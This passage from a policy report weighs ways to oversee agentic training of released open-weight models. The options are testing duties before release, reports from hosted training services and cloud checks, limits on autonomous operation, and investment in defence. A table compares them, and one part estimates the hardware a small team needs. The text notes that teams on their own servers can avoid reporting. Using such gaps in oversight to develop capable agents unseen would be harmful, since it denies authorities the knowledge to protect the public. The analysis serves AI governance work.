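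Developers who release weights could instead be required to give the model some agentic training before release, test the result for dangerous abilities and send the findings to an authority. One such evaluation would be relevant to every team that later trained the model, and those teams would not have to file anything. Testing before release matters because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The evaluation might still miss abilities that longer training or a better teacher model could add. *Beyond Training* also summarises work by Williams and colleagues, who similarly favour guidance and duties for the original developers before direct regulation of those who modify their models.

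Duties on training services and cloud providers do not cover a team that owns its hardware. In 48 days, a single server with eight H100 chips could supply as many chip-hours as DeepSWE's training run used, although fitting the training into its memory would take some work. The distillation that produced SWE-agent-LM-32B would take about eight hours on the same server at 40% utilisation. A duty at release would still apply to the base model, but only if the developer complied and the weights were not already public. *Beyond Training* also cites Alexander, who argues that capable open models have made control through large computing providers partly obsolete, and Gomes, who argues that restricting those models without also governing hardware would only move the risk elsewhere.

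Restricting releases could also seriously harm research. If testing duties led companies such as Alibaba and Meta to keep their weights private, outsiders could no longer run most of the experiments that show what agentic training does. A duty to test and report would do much less harm than a power to forbid release, although even required testing could discourage a university or non-profit from publishing a model.

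### Who would learn of the training

The approaches differ in when an authority would hear about an agent and in who would do the work. For a small team that trains a released model, they compare like this:

| Approach | Who would learn of the agent | When | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and designation | The authority, if someone notices the agent | Usually after release | Testers, then the provider if designated |
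| Regulating large developers | Nobody | Never | Large developers only |
| Limits on autonomous operation | The operator, and an authority only if operators must report | When the agent runs | Everyone who runs agents for long tasks |
| Reports by hosted training services | The service, then the authority | During training | The service, with a loss of privacy for customers |
| Checks by cloud providers | The provider, but it would see only a customer and some chips | When the customer rents the chips | Providers and their customers |
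| Testing before weights are released | Nobody, though the authority would know what the model could become | Before the team starts | Developers of open models |

Reports from a hosted service could make designation more useful, since the Commission would at least know which agents to examine. But a team that wanted to avoid attention would train on its own hardware, so the reports would mainly cover companies that had no reason to avoid it.

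### Defence instead of registration

If a determined team can always avoid filing, governments might do better to assume that capable agents will spread and prepare for their misuse. That could mean repairing software faster, isolating critical systems, screening orders for dangerous biological materials and improving outbreak detection. These defences do not depend on knowing who trained an agent, so they apply whether it came from a registered company, a foreign laboratory or an anonymous download.

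For a world where dangerous abilities have spread widely, Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly call for massive investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient to malicious use of AI. Amodei also expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

The case against registering runs as small as DeepSWE's is strong. A register that depends on honest filing would collect thousands of entries from university groups and start-ups, and probably none from anyone planning an attack. Officials who spent time on those entries would have less time to protect hospitals or power grids.

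It is a weaker reason to abandon oversight of large developers. Defenders need to know which abilities are coming, and the largest laboratories are likely to see most of them first. If AI is to do much of the defending, governments also need to know whether the models they rely on are safe. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept both points and would keep special rules for the frontier while investing in resilience. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's plan that also combines frontier rules with resilience. The plan would write state laws such as SB 53 into federal law, strengthen the government's centre for testing frontier models, and add a resilience strategy for compute, biodefence and cybersecurity.

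Defence also has limits. A hospital may need months to replace software that an agent can attack within hours of someone finding a flaw, and some biological threats have no ready countermeasure. Protection against outside attackers does little when a company has given an agent passwords and a poorly chosen task. The company's own restrictions on the agent's access matter more then.

Testing open models before release would help defenders even if nobody registered later training runs. If a laboratory found that a week of agentic training taught its model to exploit a common kind of server, it could delay the release and warn the software's maintainers. They would then have some time to fix the software before anyone outside the laboratory could repeat the training.
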